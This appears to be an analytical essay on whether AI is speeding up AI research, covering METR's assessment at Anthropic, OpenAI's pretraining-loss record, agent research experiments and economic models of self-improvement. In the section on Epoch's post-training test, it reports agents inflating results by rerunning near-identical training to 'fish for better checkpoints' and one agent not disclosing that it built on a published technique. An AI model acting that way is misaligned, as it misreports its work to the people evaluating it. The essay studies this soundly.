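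A company can also use a staff survey to argue that AI is contributing little. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on one to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

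### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Finding out whether the models themselves are improving faster requires comparing models from several years, preferably including unreleased ones. METR made this comparison in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Between August 12 and October 29, a METR team with the combined hours of two and a half full-time employees worked inside the company and held about fifteen interviews with staff. The team examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

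The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. On that index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 in March 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

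The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that points on the index have no natural size, unlike degrees or meters. A ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not be as large as one lower down, depending on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied such assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

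Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. The usual analysis may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would mean the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would mean 1.4 is too low.

METR's overall judgment also drew on interviews and internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check how the team reached this estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and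 details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. On the simplest reading of that figure, if Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, the company would have been moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

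The 80 percent is much less certain than the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not a cause. It also thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

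The estimate also allows a rough check of the code figures. By Kwa's formula, 45 times the code would mean 6.7 times the research labor, which by Greenblatt's formula would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Delay may explain some of the difference, since research done in the summer may not reach a finished model until the winter. But the most likely reason is that much of the extra code is far less useful per line than the code people used to write.

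Anthropic's public estimates rose during the year. In April it wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). But in the unpublished version, Anthropic wrote that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

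Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic's August statement compared it with what the pace would be now without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Cotra can be right about the threshold and Anthropic can also be right that AI had not doubled its speed.

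### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers the most specific alternative explanation for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and was about the same size, so it could have come from the same improvement in method.

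This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that judgment relies on evidence that is not public. Reasoning training and AI assistance could also have both contributed at different times.

A second possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview, the model its staff began using in early 2026, and then returned to something like its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos might be an unusually large model, and that progress could slow again once the computing power behind Anthropic's models returned to trend. Later internal models continue the faster trend, which makes this less likely, but a jump could still account for part of the speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew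 METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a pace 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the later progress well.

Either way, a single change in slope, measured over one year, can't show whether Anthropic's pace will keep rising, as it would have to in an intelligence explosion. The subtitle of Cotra's article mentions superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

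Later in November, OpenAI published a very different kind of measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss shows how badly a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which none of them had seen in training.

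GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, so small differences in loss can matter a lot.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

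Reasoning training can't explain this acceleration, because OpenAI measured the loss of models that had only been through pretraining. But *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers another explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. A model known as Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and started using its idle computing power within about six months.

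The numbers are consistent with such a stall. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the fitted line falls by only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026. That suggests OpenAI's pretraining made little progress between GPT-4 and Spud, and almost any recovery would look dramatic after that. The acceleration is more likely to be lasting if the loss keeps falling as fast once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and computing power. Even then, the loss would not show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research.

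Loss also leaves out much of what makes models more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared models that anyone can download and whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. So loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that abilities are growing seven times as fast.

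### Was an acceleration visible in mid-2026?

In the summer of 2026, a skeptic could argue from the models companies had released that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) expects very fast progress and never believed this argument, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls it "a valid claim" on the public evidence. Many people who took self-improvement seriously also expected little acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

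The skeptics' claim now looks wrong about Anthropic. The acceleration had probably begun in late 2025, months before they denied it, but some of the clearest evidence was in models that only Anthropic's staff could use. OpenAI's pretraining had also sped up by then, whatever the cause, but the company had not yet published the record of it. A defender of the claim could still cite the low end of METR's range, 1.1, but would have to explain why the method that gives the lowest estimate is the right one.

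Other doubts from the same months have held up better. Noah Giansiracusa said that AI-written code did not amount to a great leap. The gap between 45 times the code and twice the progress supports him in one respect, because it shows how little can be inferred from code. Nathan Lambert doubted that progress would keep accelerating, and a single change of pace at each company does not refute him.

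### Work that a computer cannot score

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and AECI combines benchmarks whose answers can be checked. Developers can train models directly on checkable tasks like these, so scores might rise faster than ability at work that can't be checked against an answer key. But the best models now get nearly everything right on some of the tests, which can hide further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

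According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude had clearly completed the user's task without needing correction. A session with an error that neither the user nor the grader noticed would count as a success. The mix of tasks may also have changed as staff learned what to hand over to Claude.

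Revenue avoids some of these problems, since customers pay for work that no benchmark covers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But the combined rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, and was becoming a larger part of the total.

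AI research is the unscored work that matters most for self-improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

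## Can AI judge research as well as carry it out?

AI has had its greatest successes on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Critics of the self-improvement forecasts often argue that AI research is different:

1. Today's models excel mainly at verifiable tasks.
2. Advancing AI also takes research judgment, which a computer can't check the way it checks a proof or a program.
3. Skill at verifiable tasks may not carry over to judgment.
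4. So success at verifiable tasks does not show that AI can run AI research.

This conclusion is only about what the evidence shows, so someone could accept it and still expect AI to have good judgment next year. People who reject it mostly dispute step 2 or step 3, arguing that AI research needs less judgment than the critics think, or that models pick up judgment while learning to solve checkable problems.

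### How models learn from checkable answers

Models are strong at verifiable tasks largely because developers can train them on such tasks directly. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect problems that come with an automatic check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
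3. A program scores each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.
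6. The cycle repeats with other problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to solve anything, so it can find methods that its developers don't know. But if all eight attempts fail, none of them is above average and the model learns nothing. The model also learns whatever scores well. If the tests for a program miss an error, training reinforces the faulty program as much as a correct one.

Developers have extended the method well beyond math and code. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a data company might hire an expert in cross-border buyouts to build a simulated workplace, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of such environments, but the expert still has to write down in advance what counts as a good result.

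Research judgment is hard to train this way. Suppose a model has to choose which of 20 ideas deserves the next three months of computing power. To score the choice, someone would have to run the project for three months and decide whether the result was valuable. To learn whether it was the best choice, they would have to run the other 19 projects too. In some fields the wait is far longer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discussed how it can take a century to confirm that an idea was a conceptual breakthrough.

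In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that systems improve themselves most where the signal is strongest. Better signals would help a model tell whether a research direction had paid off. But they treat choosing what deserves evaluation as a separate problem, which the ranking does not cover.

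### The shadow evaluation

Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with a fixed score, which leave out much of research judgment. A few developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, but reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

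For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team led from Princeton University, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' results. The team calls this method a "shadow evaluation".

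One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect that a model for analyzing tables has been given data unlike its training data. Each agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.8 and a scaffold called OpenClaw, software that gives a model tools and lets it start helper agents. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for graphics processors, its own computer and web access. The team added the sixth day after the agents submitted drafts that the agents' own reviews rated as weak rejects.

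The agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers.

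| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The team read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures. The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable. They tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and treated weak negative results as real findings. The agent working on tables tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

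The agents also responded to criticism without creativity. Each could send its paper to a helper agent that saw only the finished document and reviewed it like a conference referee. In fifteen rounds of revision, the helper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they rarely redesigned an experiment.

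The agents didn't start over when an approach failed. The one working on tables discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then kept to its negative conclusion for the rest of the six days.

The agents also managed their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use everything.

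Finally, they drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have turned them away without a review.

Researchers have long expected AI to struggle more with coming up with ideas than with engineering. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reported this view from interviews two years earlier, and many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 shared it. The shadow evaluation supports the expectation about engineering, but the agents' initial ideas were fine. The agents failed at testing those ideas properly and at deciding what to do when the tests went badly. This fits better with the minority view in the 2025 interviews that picking the good ideas would be the hard part.

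The helper agent's harsh reviews may be good news for automation. If AI can judge research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could train judgment by using the reviews as the score in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the helper can tell good papers from bad ones or would reject everything. The helper was also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One of the outside AI review tools recommended accepting early drafts.

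### How much two rejected papers can show

An obvious objection is that the scaffold hurt the model's performance. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) presented the study to a wider audience in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. One reader of the essay pointed out that keeping track of time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced the team to reset the tables agent's session 14 times, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

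The team's best answer is a rerun of the tables question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent made a different mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to work with, a clear improvement, but again ran experiments too small to settle anything and made no original contribution. So OpenClaw alone can't explain the failure, though a scaffold designed for research might still do much better.

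Other limits are harder to remove. The study included only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them toward weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose that some of the team's leaders were already skeptical of imminent runaway self-improvement.

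The study also did not test human researchers on the same questions under the same conditions. The original researchers had months and far more processor time. Most people would also fail to write a top conference paper in six days, so the study shows that the agents fell short of a high standard, but not how far they were from a competent human.

The models tested are also no longer the newest, since Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by October. In the study, Opus 4.8 did noticeably better when it reasoned at length than when it didn't reason, which suggests that some of these weaknesses shrink as models improve. The team planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

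### A test with a number to beat

In a related experiment for Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two somewhat newer models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. That technique came from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

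Only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the starting point, apparently by copying older methods. Judged generously, it achieved 35 percent of the human paper's gain. But its method made training much slower, and for the same running time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not help. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues, so its result may understate what the company's internal models could do.

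Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance variation. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The Princeton team had found no comparable cheating, possibly because its agents had no single number to raise.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, so for them the task was closer to reproducing a result than discovering one. Even so, neither matched it. Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of the published technique, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. The agents had trouble making a good idea work even when they had probably already seen it, which complicates the critics' view that AI can already carry out research and lacks only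 the judgment to direct it.

Epoch found the models much more capable at its own everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks from graphic design to planning research projects, using the standards Epoch applies to people. Fable 5.1 and Astra averaged 65 percent. In an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI failed every task. An average over such different tasks is weak evidence of how well the models plan research, but Owen and Bye likewise report that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year ago would have. The failures of summer 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what models will be able to do in 2028.

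### Patel's analogy with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel used to share some of the critics' doubts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the effort companies were putting into teaching models one skill after another, and argued that if a system that learns like a human were close, training on verifiable outcomes would be "doomed". Less than a year later, he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030.

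Mathematics changed Patel's mind most. In 2024 models could barely solve any high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields, but argues that it solved the prize problem without that ability.

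He then argues that the missing ability matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so the invention of topology was worth more to them than solving any one puzzle. AI companies mostly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. By his account, the past fifteen years of progress in deep learning needed little new theory. If so, a system that keeps combining known ideas and retains whatever improves the results could advance AI research considerably, even if it never produces a deep question.

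Patel's example is the Transformer. He reports an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. This shows that the Transformer was a small step from known ideas, but that step could still have been hard to identify, since researchers in 2015 also had many other promising ideas that led nowhere. A system that can test thousands of combinations of ideas depends less on guessing which will work, provided that each test is reliable and takes little compute.

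### What people contributed to the proofs

The mathematical results are as remarkable as Patel suggests. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, reports that OpenAI announced 722 papers on October 6, each solving a famous open problem. He had tried and failed to solve several of these problems himself. By December, the recent results listed in Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, included AI proofs of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a far-reaching statement about prime numbers.

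An AI's judgment in choosing a research problem is best assessed separately from its success in finding a method. People had already posed the famous problems, often decades earlier, and agreed that they were important, so an AI that picks one of them needs hardly any judgment of its own about which questions are worth asking.

Researchers have credited AI with the core ideas behind two new algorithms. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster way to find the cheapest set of connections in a network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that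 the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Some proofs relied more on human work. OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The outside experts who accepted the proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof builds on (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026). But human mathematicians normally build on earlier work too.

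These cases weaken step 3 of the critics' argument. Solving a hard problem takes research judgment, because a mathematician has to guess which intermediate results will be useful and when to abandon an approach. Reinforcement learning can reward good guesses even if the checker tests only the final answer, because attempts with better guesses succeed more often. So AI can evidently learn some judgment, at least when working on a problem that someone else has stated.

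There is much less evidence that AI can choose good problems. In September, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought that models still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*). The autumn proofs are little evidence either way, because the problems were already famous. Braverman's essay is about mathematicians continuing to decide which mathematics matters when proofs are easy to produce. That decision is partly about what people want, and AI companies don't face it in the same form.

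Patel probably concedes too much when he says that AI's progress has leaned toward easily verified parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted results on the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of those by AI, compared with a quarter of those by people over the past decade.

Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's job. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50 percent more productive, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Coming up with theorems, reorganizing the results and understanding them still take time. Patel could reply that an AI company's staff have less need to understand each improvement, as long as the next model is better.

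### Experiments are harder to check than proofs

A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty. An experiment on a new training method may take thousands of hours of processor time, and its result varies by chance from one run to the next. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Someone has to decide what data to use, how many times to repeat the experiment and whether a small gain is real. Research judgment includes deciding what evidence would settle a question, but a mathematician with a stated theorem hardly faces that decision, because a valid proof is enough.

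The agents in both experiments were weak at judging research. In the shadow evaluation they dropped good ideas after poor tests, and in Epoch's they reported noise as progress. Epoch's result is harder for Patel to explain because the task had a clear numerical target, and his argument implies that AI should be good at that kind of AI research. He can fairly answer that the models behind the autumn proofs are newer than the ones tested, and that AI went from bad to very good at mathematics in a short time.

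Cindy Wu objected to Patel on X that setting the target is most of the work, because developers have to turn a vague aim, such as general intelligence, into a measure that a model can't game, and then find data that teaches it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open math problems it can solve. He adds that major advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers developed the Transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

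Patel cites a study he funded that compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, and they can measure whether it helped.

This reply is good for pretraining, where the measure is clear, but weaker for the rest of AI development. Ivanov's comparison showed that models can become more capable without getting better at predicting text. A company could combine many measures, but it would have to decide how much each one matters and notice when a model had learned to score well on all of them without becoming more useful.

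Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make rapid progress on work with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems faster and cheaper. They don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement, because the slowest part of the work would limit the overall pace. If half of AI research were open-ended and AI could not help with it, making the other half a hundred times as fast would not quite double the overall pace. If the open-ended share were only 2 percent, the pace would rise about 34-fold. Much of the disagreement with Patel is therefore about the size of that share, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

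### What result would decide the matter

Repeating the shadow evaluation with the latest models would help, especially with more papers, human researchers working to the same deadline, and graders who don't know which papers AI wrote. If the agents did as well as good researchers, critics could no longer point to open-ended research as something AI can't do. But if the agents failed again, Patel could still be right, because he thinks AI companies can make enormous progress without much research of that kind.

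In a more decisive experiment, an AI company would give two projects the same computing power and six months to build the best model they could. AI would carry out the experiments in both projects, but people would choose them in one and AI would choose them in the other. Outside evaluators would then compare the models on tests chosen after training had finished, including tasks with no answer key.

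If the model from the AI-run project were just as good, the critics' argument would no longer matter in practice, either because AI had acquired research judgment or because the work had never needed much of it. If the model from the human-led project were clearly better, judgment would be a bottleneck, and the size of the difference would show roughly how much it mattered. Luck could also produce a difference between a single pair of projects, so the company would have to repeat the comparison, perhaps with small models, and see whether the gap narrowed with each new generation of AI.

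## Do diminishing returns or limited computing power stop the feedback?

If AI systems could do all of AI research, including the parts that take judgment, research would speed up, but perhaps only once, as in the imaginary laboratory that settled at one new model a quarter. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to lead to enough extra research that the next one comes sooner. Critics give two main reasons why this might not happen. Good ideas may get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and both human and AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

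### The threshold for acceleration

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. It contains two quantities. L is research labor, and A is software efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. As an example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In Jones's model, A improves at this speed:

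dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ shows how well research divides among many workers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (unrelated to the β in Kwa's formula for code) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition for acceleration then takes four steps:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is L^λ × A^(−β).
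2. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above 0, this growth rate falls as A rises. A company that relies on people has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace.
3. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling A lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β).
4. This growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

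The ratio r is the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 2, then β is 0.5, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Each doubling then takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about 8.5 months. If r is 0.5, then β is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the second takes 24 months.

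| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| First ten together | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

In all three cases, the software improves at the same speed at first and keeps improving. Knowing the pace of progress when AI takes over the research would therefore help very little in predicting what happens next.

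At r = 2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Ord shows that this depends on treating the feedback as continuous, when each round actually takes some time, which he calls the generation time. The tenth doubling in the table would take 16 days, but a pretraining run can take three months. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and growth never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring a larger gain than the last. Some rounds could also be short, since AI can improve the software around a model without training a new one.

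Ord also observes that this model accounts for growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could work on their own intelligence as well as their efficiency.

### How fast ideas are getting harder to find

If progress has been steady, researchers can estimate r from two growth rates. Software efficiency's growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β), stays constant only when growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That happens when A grows r times as fast as L. So r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

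Cunningham, the lead author of the paper and a METR researcher, and eight fellow economists put both rates at about a tripling each year. Their estimate of r is therefore about 1, right at the threshold. But the published estimates of efficiency growth that they collected differ widely. If research effort has tripled each year, these estimates imply very different values of r:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
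|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Some estimates suggest that staff numbers at the leading companies only double each year. If total effort doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6. But effort may have grown much faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months. The threefold estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, before AI did much of the work, so it doesn't measure whether the extra effort led to faster efficiency gains.

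The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more skeptical conclusion in November 2026. Smith (2026) summarizes their case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

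Their conclusion makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, including in the r = 2 column of the first table, where progress runs away. To prevent an explosion, ideas would have to get harder to find faster than AI labor multiplies. The same is true of the growing amount of research that each improvement requires. If the next improvement takes 50 percent more research than the last, but the last one doubled the amount of research that AI can do, the next one will still arrive sooner.

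The same objection applies to evidence from other fields. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. But a better tractor doesn't do agricultural research, so these industries never had the feedback in dispute.

### How strong the loop is today

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. At present people still do much of it, so doubling software efficiency does not double research effort. To find out whether today's partial loop could sustain an acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

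- the returns to research, which they put at about 1
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes with one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points that better software adds, which they put at 6.5 for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or about 4.5 for every doubling

The product has to be greater than 1, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency roughly double research effort. If r is 1, that is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last.

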